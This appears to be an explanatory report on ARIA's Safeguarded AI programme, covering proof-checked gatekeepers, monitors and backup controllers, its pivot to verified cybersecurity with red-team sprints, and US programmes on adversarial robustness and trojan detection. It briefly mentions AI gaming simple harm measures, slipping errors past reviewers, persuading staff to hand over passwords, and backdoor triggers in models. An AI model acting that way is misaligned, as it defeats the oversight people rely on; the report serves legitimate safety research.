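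ARIA argued in its thesis that ordinary tests can reveal problems but give little reassurance when they find none. Testers can try only a finite number of questions, and users later combine models with other software in ways that nobody checked. Very little research was going into mathematical guarantees, because many people thought them impossible or too slow to be useful. ARIA wanted to give AI the kind of safety guarantees that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

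Dalrymple planned to keep the most powerful AI locked in a secure facility and release only narrower products. Each product would come with a proof covering one particular use, and the plan did not involve proving that a chatbot is safe.

### From a model of the world to a checked proof

People who know the application, such as grid engineers, first write a mathematical model of the parts of the world that matter for the task, with help from AI assistants. The assistants might extract figures from spreadsheets, turn scientific papers into equations or suggest corrections. People review every change, much as programmers review one another's code. The thesis limits these assistants to roughly human-level ability, presumably because a much more capable one could get a mistake past its reviewers.

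The same people write a safety specification, which defines harm mathematically and limits its probability. How much risk to accept is partly a political question, so the thesis also proposed that groups of affected people deliberate about it.

A far more capable AI, kept in the secure facility, then trains a controller to do the job. It must also produce a proof certificate, an argument that the controller meets the specification in every situation the model allows. A small proof checker accepts or rejects the certificate. Nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof, or even understand the proof, because checking an argument is much easier than finding one. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, say a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a checker.

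An accepted controller goes into service with a simpler backup controller and a monitor that watches for signs that the real world no longer matches the model. In one design in the thesis, the system checks before every action that the backup could still reach a safe state afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over, and the previous check has already shown that it can reach a safe state from there. The backup's safety proof needs to rest on weaker assumptions than the main controller's, since a surprise that invalidates one proof might otherwise invalidate both.

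ARIA called this arrangement a "gatekeeper". Dalrymple and his co-authors, who include Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio, use the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a wider family of methods that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Bengio also became Safeguarded AI's Scientific Director.

### The guarantee, with a small example

The guarantee has this form:

*For every starting condition the model allows, the probability that the controller causes harm is at most p.*

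In the thesis's example, *p* is 1 in 10,000. The words "for every" matter because some uncertainties have no trustworthy probabilities. An engineer may know how often a generator breaks down but have no good estimate of how likely each pattern of demand is. The proof can use the breakdown rate, but it has to hold for the worst pattern of demand.

Suppose a small grid has three generators, each able to supply 60 megawatts, and demand never exceeds 100 megawatts. (All the figures are invented.) Each generator has at most a 0.5% chance of breaking down on a given day, independently of the others, and a broken one stays off until midnight. The specification requires the probability of a blackout on any given day to be at most 1 in 10,000.

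The AI proposes a controller that keeps all three generators running. Any two of them can meet the highest demand, so a blackout requires at least two breakdowns. The chance that both generators in a given pair break down is at most 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025. There are three pairs, so the probability of a blackout is at most 3 × 0.000025 = 0.000075, or 0.75 in 10,000. The checker can confirm each step, so it accepts the controller.

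Another controller saves fuel by running only two generators, and the third takes a day to start. One breakdown is then enough to cause a blackout when demand is high, and the chance of at least one breakdown is about 1%, a hundred times the limit. There is no valid proof that this controller meets the limit, so the checker would reject any certificate the AI offered.

The accepted proof is still only as good as the model. If all three generators depend on one gas pipeline that the model omits, and the pipeline fails one day in a thousand, the true risk of a blackout is more than ten times the limit, even though every step of the proof is valid. The monitor can detect falling gas pressure only if someone thought to measure it. It might then hand over to the backup, which could disconnect factories that had agreed to this in advance.

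One of the programme's teams, SAGEflex, studies how AI could coordinate millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the electricity grid, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*. The team says the industry has not adopted the AI methods that might do this because they lack safety guarantees. The team's first job was to write specifications and a series of test problems, from easy to hard.

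ARIA later relaxed the guarantee. It originally required a proven limit, but in a revised thesis it also allowed estimates that would become correct if a computer could run for ever, provided the method also searched actively for the worst cases. Nobody can say how wrong such an estimate might be after a day of computing. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and write that strong guarantees need level 8 or above, but ARIA accepted level 7 in the revised thesis. This brought the programme closer to an approach that Bengio favours, in which neural networks estimate how probable different theories of the world are. ARIA does not say that he prompted the change.

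### Three areas and £59 million

ARIA meant each of the programme's three areas to refute a common doubt. The tooling area would show that people can write a specification of what safety means in the real world. The machine-learning area would show that AI can produce controllers that meet such a specification and still perform well. The applications area would show that somebody would use these controllers.

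| Part | Job | Money | Teams | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tooling: theory | Define languages for models, specifications and proofs | Some of what the other parts leave | 22 projects | Final document due September 2026 |
| Tooling: backend | Build the software, including the proof checker | £14.2m, shared with interfaces | 3–6 planned across both parts | 27 months |
| Tooling: human-computer interfaces | Let experts write and inspect models and specifications | Shared with backend | As above | 30 months |
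| Tooling: sociotechnical integration | Work out who sets acceptable risks, and how | £3.4m, then £1m | 6 at first | Up to 18 months at first |
| Machine learning, first phase | Plan the organization and its research | £1m | Up to 5 | 3.5 months |
| Machine learning, second phase | Do all the machine-learning research | £18m | 1 non-profit | 2026 to 2027 |
| Applications, first phase | Find users and write test problems | £5.4m | 9 | To March 2026 |
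| Applications, second phase | Build products and put them to use | £8.2–8.4m | 2–4 | To the end of 2027 |

The sums in the table leave nearly £8 million of the £59 million for the theory projects and any other costs.

ARIA chose 22 theory projects, most of them at universities, and expected them to produce one shared document the length of a dissertation. The document would define languages precise enough for a proof checker and general enough to describe both an epidemic and a power grid. ARIA planned to judge the theorists largely by how much they built on one another's work, which is a sensible way to discourage them from working separately.

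The backend and interface teams faced a go/no-go point after 12 months. ARIA would ask whether the backend teams had worked out what the software needed to do, and whether the interface teams had designed and tested a few examples.

ARIA reserved its sociotechnical funding for social scientists, lawyers and economists (ARIA, 2024). The six teams it funded included one at the University of Warwick studying how to combine different people's preferences about safety, and one at the Institute for Law & AI working on AI that follows the law.

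ARIA moved the call for the applications area from last to second because readers of the first version of the thesis worried that the tools might be useless in practice. It wanted likely users to influence the design. ARIA looked for problems that scientists already understood, that were not too sensitive to small changes in starting conditions, and where a working solution might be worth billions of pounds. It announced nine teams in April 2025 and hoped that at least one operator would be using the technology in earnest by 2028.

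ARIA excluded verified software from the call, although it thought this application highly suitable for a simple gatekeeper. It did so because its mission is to change what people believe is possible, and it judged that the AI community already considered verified software possible and valuable. ARIA later changed its mind and made cybersecurity the programme's main application.

### One organization for the machine learning

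The machine-learning area was the largest single investment. ARIA wanted one non-profit to do all the research in this area because it considered the results dangerous. A method for making AI reliably obey any specification would also work for a harmful one. The machine-learning organization would therefore work in secret and have a board to decide what to release, while those working on tooling had to publish their software under open licences.

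ARIA offered up to five teams a share of £1 million to write full proposals over three and a half months. Each team would have the equivalent of one or two full-time people. Groups without this funding could still compete for the £18 million, and ARIA warned that it might fund nobody. Applicants who missed the first-phase deadline could send in a short proposal and, if it was good enough, discuss their ideas with the programme's staff and its Scientific Director.

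The full proposal could have up to 40 pages on the organization's governance, security and finances, but only 10 on its technical plans. ARIA also required promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders. Companies and universities could not do the research themselves, though they could set up a separate non-profit to do it. These conditions suited the danger ARIA saw, but they left a new organization with a great deal to do in two years, including hiring top researchers who could earn far more elsewhere.

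ARIA's timetable also left little room for delay. The machine-learning organization was to approve the requirements for the backend and interfaces in May 2026, a few months after it started work. The theorists would deliver their document in September 2026, about three months after the go/no-go point for the teams who had to turn it into software. Those teams would finish in August or September 2027. The applications teams could use early versions of the tools, but they would have the finished ones for only about four months before they had to deliver working products or pilots at the end of that year. Most of the other parts also depended on a single organization that did not yet exist.

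### The hope for an agreement

Dalrymple aimed to improve the power grid, and hoped that a successful demonstration would also persuade scientists, companies and governments that they could get much of the benefit of powerful AI without releasing it directly. ARIA later wrote that the original thesis aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI "should only deploy through verifiable 'gatekeeper' frameworks". Systems built this way would eventually help defend people against any dangerous AI that others released.

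In an appendix to the thesis, Dalrymple uses a simple game to show why such a consensus might last. Two rivals each choose between the safe approach and mainstream AI. A catastrophic accident is worth 0 to both, and winning the race with mainstream AI without an accident is worth 1. Dalrymple assumes that the safe approach would take ten years to make the world safe enough for unrestricted AI and would earn about 17% of mainstream AI's economic value in the meantime. The table gives each player's average payoff.

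| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Player chooses mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does best by matching the rival's choice. If each trusts the other to choose the safe approach, neither gains by switching, so an agreement can hold. If they do not trust each other, both choose mainstream AI and end up worse off. Proof certificates could help, because rivals can check them without trusting whoever produced them.

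The result depends heavily on the risk of an accident with mainstream AI, which Dalrymple set at 50% to represent maximum uncertainty, not as an estimate from evidence. With his other numbers unchanged, a player gains by breaking the agreement with a safe rival whenever the risk is below about 34%. Many people who worry about AI would put the risk lower than that, so they would need another reason to keep the agreement, such as a penalty for breaking it.

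### Can anyone describe the world well enough?

Long before ARIA existed, critics doubted that anyone could prove an AI system safe in the real world. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) points out that programmers verify ordinary software against a known model of a machine, whereas a robot works in surroundings that its designers only partly know. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) argues that checking a specification for an agent in the physical world would require a complete physical model of that world.

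*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a similar warning from Sanjit Seshia and colleagues, who work on verifying AI, that it might be impossible even to list the features of the environment that a model must include. Seshia nevertheless became a core author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, so he evidently did not think the problem was hopeless.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an incomplete model can still be useful. It can include its own uncertainty and allow for a range of human behaviour without predicting what each person will do. They also argue that an AI could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity only if the world were predictable enough to model. They say that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit.

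The point about openness is good, because a regulator can't challenge the claim that three generators fail independently unless someone has written it down. The argument from dangerous AI is weaker. An AI's success would show that it can predict the world, but it might do so using knowledge that no person could inspect, and the gatekeeper needs a model that people can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a model of human behaviour may have to sacrifice either accuracy or clarity.

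Small errors also add up. If the model has a probability ε of being wrong at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that a proven guarantee over *n* steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A grid controller that acts every five minutes takes 288 steps a day. By this calculation, engineers would need to be confident that ε was below about 1 in 3 million to keep the risk from modelling errors below 1 in 10,000 a day. They would probably need years of experience with the same grid to establish this. The formula is deliberately cautious, because many modelling errors do no harm, but people can easily read more certainty into a figure such as 1 in 10,000 than the evidence supports.

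### Can anyone write down what people value?

Even with a perfect model of the world, someone would still have to define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that the word is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler measure of harm may work in ordinary conditions, but a powerful AI optimizing for it may find ways to score well while doing harm. They also consider requiring an AI never to give advice that it believes to be harmful. Verifying this would require a reliable way to read the AI's beliefs, which nobody has.

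The thesis's example of a specification shows how easily a definition can go wrong. It counts people as harmed by the AI only if they would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing. That seems fair for a kitchen robot but not for an AI running a power grid. A grid with nobody controlling it would soon fail, so almost no blackout the AI caused would count as harm under this definition. Engineers would have to compare the AI with the existing control system instead. ARIA offered the formula only as an illustration, and reviewers would probably catch this mistake, but they could miss subtler ones.

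Dalrymple and colleagues respond that most approaches to AI safety share this difficulty, because they need some formal statement of what an AI should do. They suggest using several specifications at once, setting cautious limits that also rule out some harmless actions, and having AI look for cases where two candidate specifications conflict. They note that engineers routinely write safety specifications for aircraft, robots and medical devices.

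This is convincing for narrow tasks, where engineers can agree on a specification such as "keep the frequency of the grid within these limits" without a theory of human welfare. It is much less convincing for a general assistant that gives medical, financial and personal advice to millions of people. Dalrymple and colleagues do not claim to have solved that problem, and they recommend guaranteed safe AI as one part of a portfolio that includes ordinary testing.

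Another objection is that proofs take too much labour, as they did for seL4. Proponents replied that AI would learn to write the proofs, and that new systems could reuse specifications and tools once somebody had paid for them. The prediction about AI has held up well for ordinary software. Proving something about a neural network that controls physical equipment is a different task, and it also needs the model and specification that critics doubt anyone can write.

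ARIA's criteria for applications favoured well-understood systems that behave predictably, where these objections are weakest. That was a reasonable way to begin, and a safer grid would be valuable in itself. But the proposed agreement would put all of the most powerful AI behind gatekeepers, including AI for tasks that nobody knows how to specify, so success with a grid would have been only modest evidence that this could work.

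## Why did Safeguarded AI change course, and what did it become?

ARIA gave up its plan for gatekeepers before the phase in which teams would have built products with them. Between November 2025 and May 2026, it cancelled the machine-learning area, dropped the second phase of applications, replaced the programme's director and published a new thesis. Safeguarded AI now pays teams to use AI to prove that important software and hardware are secure.

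### Thirteen months of changes

In November 2025, shortly before the deadline for proposals to run the £18 million machine-learning organization, Dalrymple had come to think he would probably choose none of the applicants. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), published on 28 November, he says it had not occurred to him that he could abandon the competition so late. He mentioned his doubts to Ammann and to ARIA's chief technology officer, who asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive when they called him.

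The ARPA model is supposed to make such decisions easy, but the manager had assumed he had to finish the process, despite his wide discretion. Stopping meant that ARIA did not have to assess proposals it expected to reject. By then, though, the applicants had already put work into their proposals, and ARIA had paid some of them to write full ones.

ARIA then dropped the second phase of the applications area, which would have used AI controllers in physical systems such as power grids. It announced the decision in an undated update, apparently in early 2026. ARIA let the first-phase teams finish their projects and considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress.

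By 30 April 2026, Dalrymple had handed over to Ammann after almost three years in charge. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents the handover as a benefit of fixed terms, which ARIA can extend by two years. ARIA hopes for new ideas and contacts from a new leader, rather than the stability most organizations would want, but Ammann also provided plenty of continuity.

Ammann's new thesis came out in May. On 20 May ARIA opened a £20 million call for cybersecurity projects, and by mid-October it had announced eight projects costing £22 million in total.

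It is unclear who directs the programme now. ARIA listed Ammann as Programme Director on 15 October 2026, but its team list no longer included her on 23 November. In early December ARIA listed no Programme Director for Safeguarded AI, although an older update on the same page still described Ammann as taking over. The list did include Dalrymple, as technical adviser, and Agustín Martínez Suñé, a formal-verification researcher and the programme's science and technology lead. Having no director would matter more than usual here, because every funded team has to agree a new target with ARIA's staff every eight weeks.

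### Faster models and a less likely agreement

In its new thesis, ARIA gives two reasons for the change. Frontier AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected, which explains why it stopped paying for its own machine-learning research. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, which explains why it changed the programme's purpose.

Dalrymple told ARIA that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and that METR's measurements showed the same thing. He now thought general-purpose models would soon gain many of the skills the programme needed, whether or not ARIA paid for them. This is a strong argument against the £18 million organization. It would have spent part of its two years hiring, and by the time it had results, anyone might have been able to buy a better model.

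Besides developing skill at writing proofs, the machine-learning area was meant to train controllers that came with evidence of their own safety. ARIA has moved some of this work to the tooling area, where the thesis proposes "neural certificates". Each certificate is a mathematical function that is hard to find but much easier to check. Suppose a controller halves the deviation in a grid's frequency at every step. The square of the deviation then falls by three-quarters each time, and anyone who confirms this knows that the frequency will settle. Nobody can write down such a function by hand for a complicated system, but a neural network may be able to learn one, and a small trusted program can then check it.

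On the international agreement, ARIA says that rapid progress falsified a hypothesis behind the gatekeeper plan, that high-risk AI might not be made openly available. ARIA offers little evidence about the state of international negotiations, but companies sell very capable general-purpose models to the public, so the leading developers have not adopted the gatekeeper plan.

ARIA's decision to drop the physical applications depends mainly on the judgement that an agreement was out of reach. Faster than expected progress in models would not have been enough reason by itself, because ARIA could have kept its original aim and built gatekeepers with commercial models, which would have been easier with better models. The judgement about the agreement is somewhat awkward, because the demonstrations were supposed to help bring the agreement about. ARIA could reply that a working product at the end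 of 2027 would have come too late to influence anyone. This seems likely, but ARIA could have foreseen the problem when it set the original timetable.

### From safer deployment to societal resilience

The new aim is societal resilience, which here means making the systems people depend on harder to attack or break. ARIA used to hope that the world would keep dangerous AI behind gatekeepers, but it now assumes that many people will have such AI.

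| | Original programme | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Show that powerful AI can do valuable work behind a gatekeeper, and build agreement to release it only that way | Make critical systems more secure and AI-made work easier to trust |
| Subject of the proofs | AI controllers acting in a modelled part of the world | Software and hardware first, physical systems and scientific models later |
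| Source of the AI | One non-profit funded by ARIA and working in secret | Whatever models the teams can get |
| First applications | Energy grids, supply chains, clinical trials and similar | Cybersecurity |
| Who has to cooperate | AI developers and governments | Owners and suppliers of critical software |

Dalrymple gave ARIA two reasons for choosing information technology. Teams get feedback much faster there than in a power station, which matters if AI is about to change society quickly. People will also need ways to oversee AI systems that carry out long research projects by themselves. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for connections that now run over the internet, and a small verified device at each end could protect those connections without rebuilding the whole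 system.

ARIA also had unusual expertise in this subject, since its new chief executive, Fisher, had created HACMS.

The programme has become more ambitious technically. Its tooling area, which once concentrated on controlling physical systems, now also covers software, chips, groups of AI agents and scientific models. But its potential contribution to AI safety has shrunk. A verified firewall might stop an AI system from breaking into a water company's network, but it would not make the AI honest or obedient, and it could not stop the AI from persuading an employee to hand over a password.

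Some of the original purpose survives. ARIA says its cybersecurity projects include work on containing AI agents. A proven barrier around an untrusted AI is a modest kind of gatekeeper. The new thesis also keeps the combination of main controller, monitor and backup as a possible later application. ARIA is considering another applications call in 2027, but the programme ends that December, so the winners would have very little time.

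The new work might also happen without ARIA. The agency excluded verified software from its first call for applications because the idea was too widely accepted, and under its new thesis an ARIA programme should still be unlikely to happen without the agency. If companies were going to develop proof-writing AI without ARIA, they might develop verified software without it too, and several start-ups are trying.

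Companies will probably supply the proofs before they supply everything else. A developer can sell a model that writes proofs, but nobody earns much by specifying exactly what an old water network's remote-access system should do and then publishing the specification for competitors to use. ARIA requires its teams to publish all their specifications and proofs, and it judges them partly on whether anyone is likely to install the result.

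Cancelling the machine-learning area was therefore a sensible adaptation, even under the original aim. The move to cybersecurity is also an adaptation, but it makes the programme less ambitious. It gives the programme a better chance of producing something useful by 2027, but ARIA will learn much less about whether an AI system acting in the physical world can come with a guarantee worth having.

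### Tools for AI agents instead of human mathematicians

ARIA says it moved the £18 million to the tooling area. Most existing proof software was designed for people, who write text files and check them one step at a time. ARIA wants a system that lets many AI agents work on very large proofs at once, and its current design is more like a database than a text editor.

Each agent would work on its own copy of the database and try different lines of proof without waiting for the others. The database would accept a new theorem only with a valid proof, so everything in it would be true as long as the proof checker and its axioms were sound. Adding a theorem would not require rechecking the whole database.

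Combining two agents' work would also be safer. Suppose one agent proves that a program never opens an account without a password, while another adds a guest login. Ordinary version-control software compares lines of text and might accept both changes. ARIA's system could identify the rule that the guest login breaks.

ARIA compares the most ambitious version of this to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, which became the basis of most business databases. Few research projects of any length have had that much influence, and this one has only until the end of 2027.

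People would concentrate on the specifications and assumptions. The interface teams are supposed to help them by finding hidden assumptions, showing unusual cases and pointing out which decisions need human attention. Social scientists and lawyers have to work out how a regulator can confirm that a supplier's proof applies to the software the supplier is actually running, since the supplier may not want to reveal the code.

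Dalrymple also hopes that AI companies will use the open toolkit to train their models. He told ARIA that a proof checker gives feedback that is much harder to cheat than ordinary software tests, because a program has to be correct in all cases, not just the ones tested. This is a striking change for a programme that had planned to keep its machine-learning research secret. Better proof-writing is probably less dangerous than a general method for making AI obey any instruction, but it still carries risk, because an AI that tries and fails to prove a program secure may have found a way to attack it.

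### Eight-week sprints

The cybersecurity teams work in cycles of eight weeks, which ARIA calls sprints:

1. For six weeks, a team builds a component and proves that it meets a written specification, under stated assumptions about what an attacker can do.
2. For one week, an independent red team tries to break it. The red team has been able to watch the work from the beginning, and it must document every attack so that others can repeat the successful ones.
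3. For one week, the team studies the red team's report and agrees its next target with ARIA.

ARIA chose short cycles because nobody knows how quickly AI will improve. A three-year contract to verify a particular program might be too ambitious when the team signs it and too easy a year later. Under the new system, a team can start with something small and attempt more as the models get better. ARIA's example is SSH, the protocol administrators use to control most of the world's servers. A team could begin with the code that reads incoming messages and checks users' identities, and might eventually replace the whole server program.

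Another of ARIA's examples involves WireGuard, a widely used method for making encrypted connections between computers. A team would verify the separate software that decides which devices may connect to which others. They would have to prove that only authorized devices can find and reach a protected machine, and that this stays true when someone adds a device, changes a key or withdraws permission. The proof would assume that WireGuard's encryption works and that the organization issues identities correctly, so it would not rule out a criminal getting in by tricking the organization into issuing a valid identity.

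Each team will typically have two to four people and can receive about £2.5–3.5 million. ARIA expects teams to spend up to £200,000 on computing in an average sprint. The schedule runs from September 2026 to November 2027, with time for about seven sprints after allowing for breaks and final reports. A team that spent the full £200,000 in every sprint would spend £1.4 million on computing, or 40–56% of its award, which could be as much as it spends on staff.

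ARIA planned to fund three to six teams but funded eight projects, at an average of £2.75 million each. This may overstretch the red team, which ARIA had expected to deal with three to five teams at a time, for £2–3 million in total. A budget of £2.5 million over seven sprints would allow about £89,000 per test with four teams, but about £45,000 with eight. The HACMS red team had six weeks to attack the quadcopter, whereas this one has one week, though it can prepare in advance and use AI. ARIA may have to pay for a larger red team if it wants the tests to remain severe.

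The programme's published sums are also hard to reconcile. ARIA still gives the budget as £59 million. But the £18 million for tooling, the £22 million for cybersecurity, and the amounts already set aside for the other tooling work and the first applications phase add up to about £64 million, without counting any theory projects. Some parts may have cost less than planned, or some of the £18 million may have gone to cybersecurity.

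More teams may still join. ARIA accepts applications at any time and reviews them every quarter, although it may fund none. A team that started after January 2027 would have less time than the ten-month minimum ARIA originally had in mind for projects.

### The evidence behind the bet

ARIA is betting that AI can make formal verification cheap enough for ordinary critical software. The usual example of how much work verification used to take is seL4, the operating-system core that protected the HACMS quadcopter. ARIA says that verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years. Anthropic put the figure at 20 in October 2026, and Fisher and colleagues reported 11 for writing the proof. These estimates probably cover different work. For example, some may include the general tools that the researchers had to build first.

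Four people working for six weeks provide a little less than half a person-year. If they worked at the rate of the seL4 project, which took 27 person-years in total, they would verify about 160 lines in one sprint. To verify a 3,000-line component, they would have to work nearly twenty times as fast, or almost eight times as fast even on the lowest estimate.

The main evidence that AI can provide such a gain is a 2025 benchmark for "vericoding", or generating a program together with a proof that it meets a given specification. Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications in three programming languages and gave them to ordinary language models. ARIA reports that the models produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (which checks Rust programs) and 27% in Lean. Part of the difference may be because Dafny's checker fills in many routine steps automatically,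 while a Lean proof usually has to spell out more of them.

These results are more than a year old, and current models presumably do better. The benchmark is still an incomplete guide to the teams' work, because it supplies the specification, which is often the hardest part of a real project, and scores each task separately. A model with an 82% chance of success on each component would complete a system of 20 independent components at the first attempt only about 2% of the time. However, the checker shows which components have failed, so the model can try those again. These failures use extra computing time but do not leave a hidden flaw in the product.

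The Lean FRO provides a more realistic example. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), a letter inviting researchers to apply for the money, describes how the Lean team used a general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer. The team then proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original data. The AI had no special training in proving theorems.

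The proof is impressive, but it covers only the new version in Lean, and people won't benefit until they replace the old library. The theorem also doesn't fully guarantee security, because it covers only files that the program compressed itself. An attacker would probably send a damaged file that no correct compressor could have produced, so a security team would need a theorem that covers every possible input.

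### Is proof better than patching?

AI has increased both the need for better defences and the means of building them. According to ARIA, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Mozilla rated 14 of them as highly severe. Another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it.

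Ammann supports using the same models to find and fix flaws before attackers can use them, but thinks this will not be enough. Attackers can use a new flaw immediately, while the owner of a power station may have to wait months for a safe moment to update its software. Each fix also removes only one flaw, whereas a proof can rule out a whole class of them.

ARIA goes further and argues that cybersecurity naturally favours the defender. Software can do only what its code and hardware allow, so a proof that it always stays within permitted behaviour would leave attackers no flaw to exploit. This applies only to what ARIA calls "pure cyber", which excludes tricking employees, misconfigured systems, tampering by suppliers and physical attacks. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. Criminals who could no longer break the software would presumably put more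 effort into the other methods, so the saving would be smaller than 30–40%.

ARIA nevertheless values a robust solution at a trillion pounds or more a year worldwide. This is 30–40% of a total cost of several trillion pounds, which ARIA supports with a European Commission estimate for 2020 and what it admits is a naive projection to 2025. The figure is a rough value for solving the entire problem, of which eight small teams could solve only a tiny part. Even so, £22 million is a small sum for testing whether the method works, and a single verified component in common use could repay it.

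A more practical worry is that verified software may not reach the machines that need it. Old equipment that operators cannot easily update is also hard to fit with a verified replacement. This is partly why ARIA prefers components that operators can add at the edge of a system, such as Dalrymple's firewall. If teams choose targets because they are easy to verify, the programme could produce excellent software without protecting the most vulnerable systems.

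### Results and reactions so far

The cybersecurity projects are too new to judge. A team that began on 1 September 2026 would have finished only one sprint by early December. ARIA says the targets include code used on millions of Android devices, so at least one project could reach a great many people if it works.

The earlier parts of the programme have produced more results. A start-up called HASH leads SAILS, a project on the supply of medicines. The SAILS team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their supply chains and picked out the most promising uses for AI with safety guarantees. It is now testing some of these uses with industrial partners. ARIA wanted this kind of preparation from the first applications phase, but it cancelled the phase that was supposed to turn the work into products. An extension or a private customer might still let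 the team develop them.

Work on the theory continues. In September 2026, when the theorists' shared document was due, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed at least eleven theory projects as active and at least seven as closed. The closed projects may simply have reached their planned end.

Most public comment on the change of course seems to come from ARIA and its staff, who have an incentive to describe it as successful flexible management. The red team's reports should provide better evidence, and ARIA wants them to be a credible external record of how each system held up. Publishing them, including the attacks that succeeded, would let outsiders judge the new programme without relying on ARIA's account.

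## What have governments planned for interpretability and robustness?

In July 2025 the US government asked DARPA to lead research on explaining what goes on inside large AI models and on stopping hostile inputs from misleading them. Safeguarded AI was not designed to do either. The US government also endorsed FROs, though for a different purpose.

### Two items in the AI Action Plan

The White House's AI Action Plan is mostly about helping American companies build and sell AI, but one short section deals with how poorly anyone understands the technology. It calls for a DARPA-led programme "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness" (archived in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025), with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, as partners. AI control means techniques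 for making a system do what its operators intend and for limiting the damage when it does not. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working when someone deliberately attacks it.

The White House also wanted the next national research strategy to prioritise these subjects, and it proposed a hackathon in which academics would look for flaws in AI systems. It set no budget or deadline for any of this. It acted mainly for military reasons. Engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake.

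In another part of the plan, on using AI for science, the White House told agencies to "use long-term agreements to support Focused-Research Organizations or other similar entities" that use AI to make scientific advances. An agency could still fund an FRO for AI safety, but this item does not call for it.

### What three earlier programmes learned

DARPA had worked on these problems before. Its Explainable AI programme (XAI) ran from 2017 to 2021. Neural networks had become good at recognizing images, but intelligence analysts and drone operators could not tell when to trust their output. Eleven teams built systems that explained their decisions, for example by highlighting the part of an image that most influenced the result. Another team studied the psychology of explanation.

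XAI's main test was whether explanations helped people. The teams ran experiments with about 12,700 participants, most of them online, and often compared people who saw a system's explanations with people who saw only its answers. The programme's managers reported in 2021 that users preferred to have explanations, but that the explanations improved users' work only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. Explanations that took a lot of effort to read could make people do worse. Experiments like these can show that an explanation is useful without showing that it accurately describes what happened inside the model.

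DARPA's next programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), dealt with inputs designed to fool a model. For example, a printed patch that looks like a meaningless pattern to a person can make an image classifier mistake one object for another. Many defences worked against one known attack but failed when the attacker adapted. DARPA announced GARD in 2019 and ran it for about four years from 2020. It wanted defences that would hold against many kinds of attack, and a theory of why models are so easy to fool.

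Some of GARD's teams built defences, and a separate evaluation group used shared software to attack them in tests on images, video and sound. DARPA released the software publicly in 2021, and it may have been more useful than any single defence. GARD did not solve the underlying problem, since in 2026 DARPA still lists attackers who adapt to a defence as an open challenge.

The intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, began its TrojAI programme in 2019 to find hidden triggers in AI models. Someone who tampers with a model's training might, for example, teach it to read a stop sign correctly unless the sign has a yellow sticker on it. Ordinary tests will miss this unless a tester happens to try the sticker.

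The US standards institute, NIST, trained large batches of models for TrojAI, about half of them with a trigger. It gave the teams some of the models, labelled by whether they had a trigger, and kept others on its own servers. Each team submitted a detector that output the probability that a model contained a trigger. NIST used a score that penalizes confident mistakes, with lower scores being better. A detector that always gave 50% would score 0.69, and the target was half that. A detector that always gave the right answer a probability of 71% would just have met the target.

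The tests began with image classifiers and later covered language models. One method that became especially important looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Another searches for inputs that behave like triggers. Researchers also found "natural" trojans, inputs that act like triggers in models nobody had tampered with. These make it harder to tell sabotage from an ordinary weakness.

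Many of TrojAI's detectors learned from hundreds of similar models already labelled as clean or trojaned, which real inspectors would not have. The more recent work on planted goals has the same limitation. Still, TrojAI shows that a government can run sealed tests for years, with one organization making the models and others trying to detect the trojaned ones.

### DARPA's work on attacks and guarantees

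DARPA has several newer programmes on AI security and mathematical guarantees. SABER, which began in 2025, is building a red team and the tools it will need to attack the AI in battlefield systems such as drones. It continues GARD's work under more realistic conditions, where an attacker has to fool a whole vehicle and not just an image classifier.

AI Quantified (AIQ) is more theoretical. Its researchers are looking for mathematics that can guarantee what an AI system can do, and they check the predictions against how real systems perform. CLARA, a programme on combining machine learning with logical reasoning, is the closest to Safeguarded AI's original aim. DARPA invited proposals for it on 10 February 2026 and requires open-source code, according to *DARPA Is Funding AI You Can Actually Prove Works* (Almeida, 2026).

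These programmes may produce useful methods, but DARPA designed none of them mainly to find out whether a highly capable model has goals of its own. DARPA's response to the Action Plan addresses that question somewhat more directly.

### AI Forge

In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop for eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. The participants agreed on a list of research problems for AI Forge, a new programme that DARPA had developed with NSF and CAISI. DARPA announced the programme in *AI Forge* (2026) on 1 June, ten months after the Action Plan.

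Matthew Marge, the programme manager, wants to combine the companies' models and computing power with the universities' deeper research. Teams get cloud access to frontier models and computing power, which partly answers the objection that outsiders can study only weaker systems.

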